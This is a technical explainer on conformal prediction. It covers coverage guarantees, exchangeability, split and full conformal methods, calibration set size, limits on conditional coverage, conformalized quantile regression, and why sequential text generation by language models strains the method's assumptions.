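# Conformal prediction: its guarantees, its extensions, and its poor fit with sequential generation

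## Prediction sets, exchangeable data and text written one token at a time

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers, and fixes in advance how often such sets will contain the correct one. It works with any predictive model, from a straight-line fit to a large neural network, and requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings or of the distribution behind the data. It does require labelled cases that the model has not trained on, and an assumption about how those cases relate to the next one. The number of computer-science preprints using the term rose from 16 in 2018 to 224 in 2023, according to *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024).

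In inherited retinal diseases, a fault in a single gene damages the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and doctors need to know which gene before a patient can join a gene therapy trial. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 15 neural networks that takes a patient's eye scans and assigns a probability to each of 63 genes. The five most probable genes included the correct one for 83.9% of test patients. A list of five stays the same length however hard the scans are to interpret, so the team also produced lists of varying length with a promised success rate of 90%. These averaged 8.1 genes and contained the correct gene 90.5% of the time.

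Each of those variable lists is a prediction set, a set of candidate answers given in place of a single prediction. When the answer is a number, the set is usually an interval. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the error rate they will accept, and the target coverage is 1 − α. For the eye scans, α was 0.1.

### From scores to sets

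Conformal prediction uses a classifier's probabilities as a rough measure of how plausible each label is. It then uses data with known answers to check how far down the ranked list of labels a prediction set must go to include the correct label 90% of the time. Adding the likeliest labels until their probabilities total 90% does not guarantee this, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, because the probabilities are the model's own estimates and may be badly overfitted. Sets built that way could contain the correct label only 75% of the time in practice.

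Those data form the calibration set, which consists of labelled cases held out from training. For Eye2Gene these were 677 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The developers had also used these patients to check the networks during development, so the set was not quite as separate from development as the theory requires. The method assigns each calibration case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave the true gene a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2, and if it gave 0.03, the score is 0.97.

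The next step is to sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 677 cases and α = 0.1, the position is 678 × 0.9 = 610.2, so the threshold is the 611th score. The added 1 counts the new case. A new patient's correct label is unknown, so one computes the score of every possible label and puts those at or below the threshold into the prediction set. If the threshold were 0.93, the set would hold every gene with a probability of at least 7%.

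Under the assumption discussed below, the resulting sets satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new input, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set. The inequality holds however poor the model is. This sounds too good to be true, and the catch lies in the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are pure noise: the sets then hold a random selection of labels, just large enough to catch the right one often enough. A good score buys short sets. Pontikos and colleagues compared three ways of constructing theirs and kept the one with the smallest sets on average for a given coverage.

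The probability in the formula is an average over possible calibration sets and possible new cases, so statisticians call the property marginal coverage. It does not guarantee coverage for a particular patient. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) gives examples from photographs of skin lesions, with a coverage target of 80%. For a squamous cell carcinoma, the classifier ranked a different cancer first, at 43.9%, but the correct diagnosis came second, at 42.5%, and was included in the set, where a doctor would see it. For a dermatofibroma, the set listed three conditions, all of them wrong. This miss is consistent with the guarantee, since a target of 80% allows up to one miss in five, but nothing in the set indicated the error.

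Sometimes a prediction set shows whether it contains the true label. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, consider a problem with only two possible labels. A procedure with valid 95% coverage can produce a set with both labels, which is certain to be right but useless, or an empty set, which is certain to be wrong. In their betting terms, it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 before seeing any data that the set will contain the true label, but someone who has seen the set may want to withdraw the offer, because the 95% describes the procedure rather than any particular set.

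### The assumption about the next case

We can use the calibration cases to draw conclusions about a new case only if all the cases, including the new one, are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, which means that any order of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but the method doesn't require independence.

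An urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and two are drawn without replacement. The second draw depends on the first, because the chance of red is 2/4 after a red ball and 3/4 after a blue one. Yet red-then-blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and blue-then-red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3. Both orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. The same is true of survey samples. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) gives the example of a sample of two from a population of N people, where drawing person A and then person B has probability 1/N × 1/(N − 1), the same as drawing B and then A.

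Shafer and Vovk illustrate exchangeability by imagining each observed value written on a tile and the tiles shaken in a bag. If the data are exchangeable, someone who sees the tiles but not their original order can do no better than to treat them as drawn from the bag at random. The newest value is therefore equally likely to be on any of the tiles, and the proof of the coverage guarantee relies on this.

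A time trend breaks exchangeability. Suppose a yearly measurement equals the number of the year plus either 0 or 0.5, decided by a coin toss. Year 1 gives 1 or 1.5, and year 2 gives 2 or 2.5. The sequence (1, 2) has probability 1/4, but (2, 1) cannot occur, so the measurements are not exchangeable, even though they are independent because each year has its own coin toss. Suppose years 1 to 9 are the calibration set for year 10, with α = 0.1 and the measurement itself as the score. The threshold is the score at position 10 × 0.9 = 9, the largest of the nine, which is 9 or 9.5. The year 10 measurement is at least 10, so it always exceeds the threshold, and coverage is zero instead of 90%. If the same ten numbers had come in random order, the last would have been the largest one time in ten, and coverage would have been exactly 90%.

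Real departures from exchangeability are seldom so stark, but they are common. Eye2Gene's top-five accuracy was 90.1% on patients from Oxford and 70.4% on patients from Tokyo, and Pontikos and colleagues attribute most of the variation between clinics to the different mix of genes in each population. Patients in Tokyo are not exchangeable with patients at Moorfields. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* uses outside test data that differ from its calibration data in image acquisition and in how common each grade of disease is, so it reports measured coverage on the outside data and does not claim that the guarantee carries over.

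One also has to choose the unit of calibration, meaning what to treat as one exchangeable case. The 677 calibration patients had supplied 31,605 images. Two scans of one eye resemble each other far more than scans of two strangers do, so swapping a scan from one patient with a scan from another would change the joint distribution. Pontikos and colleagues combined each patient's scans into one prediction and calibrated on patients, with one score for each. They also kept members of the same family on the same side of the split between development and test data. Because they calibrated on patients, their 90% figure applies to patients and not directly to single scans.

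### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, meaning the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Some rule then selects a token, the program appends it to the prefix, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. Models of this kind are autoregressive: each output becomes part of the next input. In the notation of Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor for each token,

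P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding strategy is a rule for choosing among them. The simplest is ancestral sampling, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes as drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities until the draw is an end marker. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced incoherent text this way. They blamed the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities add up to a real chance of picking an absurd one.

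Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. Suppose the prefix is "The patient has a" and the model gives "fever" 0.5, "cough" 0.3, "rash" 0.15 and everything else 0.05 in total. With p = 0.9, the nucleus is "fever", "cough" and "rash", and the chance of "fever" rises to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The nucleus is like the uncalibrated prediction set from the shortcut above, because p is a share of the model's own probability that nobody has checked against correct answers.

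Beam search looks for the most probable complete text, which would take too much computation to find exactly. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats.

The token a decoding strategy selects at one step changes the probabilities the model computes at the next, sometimes drastically. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, using beam search with 32 partial texts. The output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They then found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases sampled at random.

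### Two kinds of prefix

During ordinary training, a language model never predicts from its own output. It predicts each token of a human-written text from the correct text before it, even where it would have chosen different tokens. Take the sentence "The scan shows a small tear in the retina". After "The scan shows a small", the model may rank "hole" above "tear". The error counts towards the training loss, but the next prediction still starts from "The scan shows a small tear". This correct text so far is called a reference prefix, and feeding it to the model is called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Teacher forcing is also convenient for computing nonconformity scores, because a labelled text supplies the correct token at every position.

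In use there is no correct text to feed in. If the model writes "hole", its next probabilities are those that follow "The scan shows a small hole". The text so far as the model itself has written it is its own prefix. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) has the mismatch in one line:

p(yₜ | own prefix) ≠ p(yₜ | reference prefix).

The model p is the same on both sides, and only the text it conditions on has changed. Text-generation researchers call this mismatch exposure bias because training exposes the model only to correct prefixes.

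Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias harms text quality, and in particular about whether early errors lead to more errors later. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested a model trained on Wikipedia articles by giving it long prefixes of four kinds: real text, the model's own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random tokens. The model tended to recover from bad prefixes and write text of reasonable quality. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses a formal measure of the effect and concludes that errors do accumulate in models trained by teacher forcing. Both experiments used models several generations old. They also concern only text quality, and a model could recover very well while still producing prefixes unlike any in its calibration data.

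The coverage guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, like further draws from the same urn. But a language model produces its own next case, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the following prediction. Campos and colleagues name this recursion as one of two big obstacles to conformal prediction for generated text, along with the very large number of possible outputs. Much of the research on this problem involves looking for another unit to treat as exchangeable, such as a complete answer or a robot's whole run from first observation to last action. The 90% in a 90% coverage guarantee is then a percentage of whichever unit is chosen.

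## 1999–2018: split conformal prediction and its finite-sample guarantee

Suppose a factory measures 19 bolts and wants to predict the length of the next one. If the lengths are exchangeable and all different, the 19 measurements divide the number line into 20 gaps, including the open-ended one at each end, and the next length is equally likely to fall in any of them. The range from the shortest measurement to the longest covers 18 of the 20 gaps, so it contains the next length with probability 18/20, or 90%, whatever the distribution of lengths. Samuel Wilks published a method of this kind in 1941, Abraham Wald extended it to several measurements at once in 1943, and John Tukey later named the gaps "statistically equivalent blocks". Statisticians call the resulting ranges tolerance regions.

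These methods did not use a predictive model, and nobody had developed them for data with dozens or thousands of input variables. Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to a model's errors, but its inventors arrived at it differently.

### Refitting the model for every candidate answer

Vladimir Vovk met Alex Gammerman at a conference in Barcelona in March 1995, as he recalls in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025). Gammerman was the new head of computer science at Royal Holloway, University of London, and soon hired Vladimir Vapnik part-time, and then Vovk. Vapnik was working on support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary that depends on only some of the training examples, called the support vectors. His work persuaded Vovk to take seriously the assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution, which Vovk had previously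 thought too narrow.

*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013, describes their first method. They tested it on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s, using 800 training images from US postal data. Given a new image, the method adds it to the training data with the label 2, trains a support vector machine on all 801 images, and checks whether the new image is a support vector. It then repeats this with the label 7. Suppose the new image, when labelled 2, is one of only 40 support vectors. If 2 were the correct label, the new image would be exchangeable with the other 800, and its chance of being among those 40 would be about 5%. That is evidence against a 2, so the method can predict a 7 with about 95% confidence.

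The method made five errors on 100 test images and left one image undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues therefore kept the support vector machine's predictions and used their method to attach a confidence to each. In 1999 Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders recast the idea in terms of p-values, which depend on how the new case ranks among the others. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

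A model's errors on its own training data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data, because training adjusts the model to those cases. A threshold taken from training errors is then too low. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) warns that intervals built this way can fall far short of their target coverage. Retraining the model for each possible label of the new case avoids this problem, because the model has the same chance to fit all n + 1 cases, which makes their errors comparable.

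Because the new case's answer is unknown, full (or transductive) conformal prediction has to try every candidate. For each candidate y, it adds the new input with the answer y to the data, refits the model, computes all n + 1 errors, and keeps y unless the new case's error is among the largest. Predicting the prices of 1,000 new houses with a grid of 200 candidate prices would take 200,000 model fits.

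### Fitting the model once

The other way to make the errors comparable is to hide the calibration cases from the model, so that they are as new to it as the new case is. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), took this step because the transductive methods had to start their computations from scratch for every new case. Researchers now call it split conformal prediction. For a numerical answer, with the absolute error as the nonconformity score, the procedure is:

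1. Divide the labelled data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the model f on the training set only.
3. Compute the score of each calibration case, sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q.
5. For a new input x, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The model now has to be fitted only once for all future cases. Candidate answers also don't need to be tested one by one, because those with a score of at most q are exactly the numbers within q of the prediction. Every interval therefore has the same length, 2q. Scores adapted to the difficulty of each case remove this limitation.

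After step 3 the calibration scores are a list of numbers, like the bolt lengths, and the threshold is an upper limit for the next number on the list. Vovk (2012) points out in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that split conformal prediction is Wilks's method applied to scores. The model can use any number of input variables, since each case is reduced to a single number.

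A disadvantage of splitting is that the calibration cases no longer help to train the model. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the effect on 506 records of Boston house values, which ranged from $5,000 to $50,000. They used 382 records for training, 99 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 100 different splits. The median width of their 90% intervals was $9,500, compared with $7,500 for the stronger of two transductive methods. At 99%, the split method had the narrower median width, $15,600 compared with $18,800. Splitting also let them handle datasets of 8,192 examples, which were large for the time.

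The interval also depends on the random split, so two people who divide the same data differently will get different intervals. To reduce this variation, Lei and colleagues considered making N splits, computing an interval with miscoverage level α/N from each, and taking their intersection. They proved that under fairly general conditions the result is wider than the interval from a single split, so they recommend splitting once.

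### The rank proof

Split conformal prediction fixes the model before computing any calibration scores, and it scores every case by the same rule. So if the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

Let R be the rank of the new case's score among all n + 1, where 1 is the smallest. Every order of the scores is equally likely, so R is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. If R is at most k, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new score, so the kth smallest calibration score, which is the threshold, lies above it. The correct answer is then in the prediction set. If R is greater than k, at least k calibration scores lie below the new score, so it exceeds the threshold and the set misses. Hence

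P(Y ∈ C(X)) = P(R ≤ k) = k/(n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). An answer whose score equals the threshold goes into the set, so ties can only raise coverage, but they may raise it past the upper limit. The lower limit goes back to Vovk and his co-workers, and Lei and colleagues added the upper one.

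Take 19 calibration houses with these errors, in thousands of dollars:

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.5, 6.3, 9.8.

With α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 6.3. If the model predicts $24,000 for a new house, the interval runs from $17,700 to $30,300. It misses only if the new error ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, which has probability 2/20. The argument uses only the order of the errors. If the largest had been 98 instead of 9.8, neither the interval nor its coverage would change.

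With a 20th calibration house, the extra 1 in the formula changes which score is used. The ordinary 90th percentile of 20 scores would be the 18th smallest, which gives coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, and the 19th smallest score gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

The upper limit also lets us notice when coverage is suspiciously high. With 99 distinct scores and a target of 90%, k is 90 and the average coverage over random splits should be exactly 90%. In the Boston experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured between 93.6% and 97.7% for three kinds of model, using the absolute error as the score. They took this as confirmation that the method was valid. The measured coverage does satisfy the lower limit, but the excess over 90% is too large to attribute to chance, and they did not explain it.

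### The smallest usable calibration set

Eight calibration cases are too few for a 90% target, because the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there are only eight scores. The threshold is then set to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. The guarantee still holds, but the set is uninformative.

The threshold is finite only if k ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1. This requires at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. These minimums apply to any model, however accurate.

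With the minimum number of calibration cases, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one unusual case determines the width of every interval. The Boston experiment had 99 calibration houses, exactly the minimum for 99% coverage. For one of the three kinds of model, the median width rose from $13,500 at 95% coverage to $29,400 at 99%, more than half the range of house values. For the other two, it rose much less, to about $16,000.

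### One calibration set, many new cases

Marginal coverage is partly an average over calibration sets, but a hospital will usually calibrate once and apply the same threshold to thousands of patients. If its calibration patients happened to be easy to predict, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will stay below 90% for as long as the hospital uses it.

We can calculate the size of this effect for independent draws from one distribution. If we replace each score with the share of the population that has a lower score, and there are no ties, the n calibration scores become n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The value this gives for the threshold is the share of future cases that the prediction sets will cover. Coverage is therefore the kth smallest of the n numbers, which follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Tukey's work in the 1940s included this result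 for tolerance regions, and Vovk applied it to split conformal prediction. Hulsman (2022) proved in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that coverage tends to be higher than the Beta distribution indicates when there are ties.

For α = 0.1 the distribution gives these figures:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
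|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest score | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 74.0% to 98.7% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 83.6% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.1% to 91.8% |

About one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85% when the set has 100 cases, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 when it has 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the variance of coverage is approximately α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so using ten times as many cases divides the standard deviation by about three. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

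The n in these formulas is the number of exchangeable cases. For Eye2Gene, that is the 677 calibration patients, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Counting their 31,605 images instead would give less than 0.2 points and lead to far too much confidence in the threshold.

The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the distribution's lower tail gives the probability of a bad calibration set. With 1,000 cases and the usual threshold, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly under 90%. A user who finds this unacceptable can ask for a stronger guarantee, that coverage is at least 1 − ε for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. Statisticians already distinguished tolerance regions of this kind from those that achieve the desired coverage on average.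 In machine learning, this is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

Vovk showed that split conformal prediction can provide it without any change except a higher threshold. A simple version of his result is that sets built with miscoverage level α have a true error rate of at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the added term is 3.4 percentage points, so one would aim for 93.4% to be fairly sure of 90%. The exact calculation, which uses the binomial distribution, is less demanding. Taking the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st is enough to secure 90% coverage for nine calibration sets out of ten, and the average coverage rises only to 91.2%.

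Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the stronger guarantee, which uses the Beta distribution, requires independent draws from a single distribution.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

Even a very large calibration set leaves open which cases the errors fall on. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure, with a range that has 95% coverage. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the clinic's population, the ranges could be wrong for every one of them and right for everybody else, and marginal coverage would still be 95%. What a patient would like is conditional coverage,

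P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x,

in which the probability no longer averages over who walks through the door.

Vovk found a milder version of this problem in a collection of 4,601 emails. He trained a classifier on 2,602 of them, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, with a target error rate of 5%, and repeated this for eight random splits. The error rate varied between 4.1% and 7.7%, with an average of 5.75%. It averaged 3.6% for genuine emails and 9.1% for spam. Messages with few dollar signs (6.7%) and messages with many (2.9%) showed a similar gap.

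To close the gap in error rates between spam and genuine email, Vovk calibrated each label separately, comparing the score for the candidate label "spam" only with the scores of calibration messages that were spam, and likewise for genuine email. The average error rates became 5.1% for genuine email and 5.2% for spam. The rank proof still applies within each label, but each label needs enough calibration cases of its own. Vovk suggests not going much below 100 per label.

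Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that ever finer categories cannot give every input its own useful guarantee. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that have a positive probability of occurring exactly, such as a patient's blood group when the model uses nothing else. Such inputs recur, so one can calibrate on the cases that share them. Vovk gave a version of the result for split conformal prediction's general setting.

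The proof starts with a patient described by continuous measurements and a region around those measurements so small that a dataset of the available size would almost never include anyone from it. It then compares two populations, A and B, that are identical outside the region. Inside it, the drug lowers blood pressure by about 12 units in A, while the outcomes in B are spread evenly over a range of a million units. Because the data almost never include anyone from the region, the method will return much the same interval for the patient in both populations. That interval must span nearly the whole million units to cover 95% of the outcomes in B, so it must be about as wide in A, where a few units would be enough. The range in B could be made arbitrarily large, so no finite interval length is enough to guarantee this coverage.

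Blood pressure cannot really vary by a million units, but a guarantee "for every possible distribution" must still cover population B, because a method that assumes nothing cannot rule it out. In classification the range of answers is finite, so the result is less extreme but no more useful, since each label, however implausible, must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. If no exact set of scans ever recurs, Eye2Gene's lists would have to average at least 57 of the 63 genes to guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient in this sense, compared with the 8.1 they actually averaged.

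Even a method that ignores the data can achieve conditional coverage, by returning every possible answer with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise. The set contains the correct answer 95% of the time for every patient, but it provides no information about any of them.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would avoid this result. They required 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without specifying the groups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% marginal coverage. Even if all the misses fell on a single group of 10%, its error rate would be 0.5/10, or 5%. They proved that no method that meets the requirement can produce intervals that are substantially shorter on average. If errors follow a normal distribution, 99.5% intervals are about 43% longer than 95% intervals, and the difference is greater for errors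 with heavier tails. Extending the requirement to groups as small as 1% would take 99.95% marginal coverage and at least 1,999 calibration cases.

The difficulty is that "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common. Much more is possible when the user names the groups beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, as with age bands, calibrating each one separately is enough. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and give each patient the highest threshold among the groups they belong to. They showed that the intervals need not be much longer than necessary if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. If the collection is too complex, the method is no better than the crude one.

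Researchers are still looking for requirements between correct coverage on average and correct coverage for each individual. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one that gives each input X a weight h(X) and requires the weighted difference between actual and target coverage to average zero. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is the familiar requirement of correct coverage for the group. The weight can also vary gradually, for instance by increasing with a patient's age.

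The alternative is to make assumptions about the data. Lei and colleagues proved that split conformal intervals approach correct coverage for nearly all inputs as the data grow, if the model converges to the true relation between input and answer and the remaining errors have the same symmetric distribution for every input. These conditions exclude data in which some cases are inherently harder to predict than others, and users usually cannot verify them.

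### What the calibration set must be

The calibration cases must be labeled, and the guarantee applies to labels assigned in the same way. If specialists diagnosed the calibration cases and sometimes made mistakes, the guarantee for a 90% prediction set applies to the diagnosis such a specialist would give, which may not be the patient's actual disease.

These cases must not have been used to train the model or any other part of the system that learns from labelled data, such as a second model that estimates how difficult a case is.

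The calibration cases must also be exchangeable with the new case. If they come from a different population, a larger calibration set cannot make up for the difference, but weighting the calibration cases can sometimes correct for it if the difference is known.

Finally, the scoring rule must be fixed before anyone examines the calibration scores. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that their proof allows a score to depend on the case itself, the training set, and the unordered collection of calibration cases and the new case. Full conformal prediction uses this last kind of dependence when it refits the model on all the cases. A developer who tries ten scoring rules on the calibration set and keeps the one with the shortest intervals breaks this condition, because the calibration cases have influenced the choice of rule and the new case has not. The rule with the shortest intervals is likely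 to be one whose threshold came out low by chance. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing the rules on other labelled data and using the calibration set only once, for the chosen rule.

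## 2019–2020: intervals and sets that widen where prediction is hard

Suppose an app predicts travel times, and half of its journeys are by train and half by car. Train journeys take up to 2 minutes more or less than predicted and car journeys up to 10, with every error in that range equally likely. If the score is the absolute error and the target is 90%, split conformal prediction gives a threshold of about 8 minutes, which covers all the train journeys and 80% of the car journeys. A train journey predicted to take 30 minutes gets an interval from 22 to 38 minutes, although it always takes between 28 and 32. Car journeys get intervals of the same length, and one in five falls outside its interval.

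Marginal coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but coverage is above 90% for the easy cases and below it for the hard ones. Intervals with exactly 90% coverage for each kind of journey would be 3.6 minutes long for trains and 18 minutes for cars, with an average length of 10.8 minutes instead of 16.

With two known groups, the app could calibrate trains and cars separately. But difficulty usually depends on many inputs at once, and nobody has a list of groups. For such cases, Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk proposed in 2008 using a second model to estimate the typical size of the error at each input, σ(x). The score becomes |y − f(x)|/σ(x), and the interval runs from f(x) − qσ(x) to f(x) + qσ(x), so it is longer where σ(x) is larger.

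Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out a weakness of this locally weighted method. The second model learns from the errors the first model makes on its own training data. A large neural network may fit those data almost perfectly, and its training errors are then of little use for predicting where it will go wrong on new cases. They instead train a model to predict the two ends of the interval directly.

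### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression estimates the average answer for each input. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates a quantile instead. The γ quantile at an input x is the value that the answer stays below with probability γ, so the band between the 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90% of the answers.

A model learns the average by minimising the squared error. To learn the γ quantile, it minimises the pinball loss,

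L(t, y) = γ(y − t) if y > t, and (1 − γ)(t − y) otherwise,

where t is the estimate and y the correct answer. With γ = 0.95, an estimate that is one minute too low costs 0.95, and one that is a minute too high costs only 0.05, so it pays to aim high. Raising t slightly lowers the expected loss at a rate of γ·P(Y > t) and raises it at a rate of (1 − γ)·P(Y < t). The two rates are equal when P(Y < t) = γ, which is the definition of the quantile. With γ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the model learns the median.

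Angelopoulos and Bates note that almost any model can be adapted to estimate quantiles by changing its loss function. The resulting band widens where the answers vary more, but its coverage has no finite-sample guarantee. Romano and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks aimed for 95% coverage, but their actual coverage ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on their settings.

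### Calibrating the band

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) corrects the band with a calibration set. One fits a lower quantile ℓ(x) and an upper quantile u(x) on the training set, and then gives each calibration case the score

s(x, y) = max(ℓ(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the distance from the answer to the nearer end of the band, counted as negative if the answer is inside. The threshold q is the calibration score in the usual position, and the prediction interval runs from ℓ(x) − q to u(x) + q. If too many calibration answers fall outside the band, q is positive and every interval is wider than its band, while if the band was too wide, q is negative and every interval is narrower. An answer is in the interval exactly when its score is at most q, so the rank proof applies unchanged.

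Suppose the app's quantile model gives a band of 28.5 to 31.5 minutes for a 30-minute train journey and 32.5 to 47.5 minutes for a 40-minute car journey. The true quantiles are 28.2 and 31.8 for the train and 31 and 49 for the car, so both bands are too narrow and cover only 75% of journey times. A train that takes 31 minutes has a score of −0.5, and a car that takes 49 minutes has a score of 1.5. If the other bands are too narrow in the same way, a large calibration set gives a threshold of 0.5, because all the trains and 80% of the cars have scores of 0.5 or less. The final intervals are 28 to 32 minutes for the train and 32 to 48 minutes for the car.

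The average length has fallen from 16 minutes to 10, but coverage is still 100% for trains and 80% for cars. CQR widens every band by the same half-minute at each end, but the train's band needed 0.3 minutes at each end and the car's needed 1.5.

Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested a variant that divides the score by the width of the band, so the ends of wide bands move further. In the travel example, its threshold is 0.1, which moves each end by a tenth of the band's width. This recovers the true quantiles exactly, but only because both bands were too narrow by the same proportion. If they had been too narrow by the same number of minutes, ordinary CQR would have been exact.

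Sesia and Candès found that, on 12 real datasets, ordinary CQR gave shorter intervals on average than this variant and a similar one. Shorter intervals can come with less even coverage. In the travel example, ordinary CQR's intervals average 10 minutes, compared with 10.8 for this variant, but its coverage is less even.

### Measured lengths

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 datasets, including medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete, with 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90%. They divided the answers in each dataset by their average absolute value, so an interval of length 2 is twice that average.

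| Method | Length, random forests | Coverage | Length, neural networks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Locally weighted | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |

CQR's intervals were more than a third shorter than the fixed-width ones and almost a quarter shorter than the locally weighted ones, with nearly the same coverage. CQR had the shortest intervals on 10 of the 11 datasets. The comparison with uncalibrated quantile regression is less direct, because Romano and colleagues let CQR use the training data to choose which quantiles to estimate, while the uncalibrated models always estimated the 5% and 95% quantiles. The coverage figures are averages over all inputs, so they are not evidence that CQR's coverage is more even across inputs.

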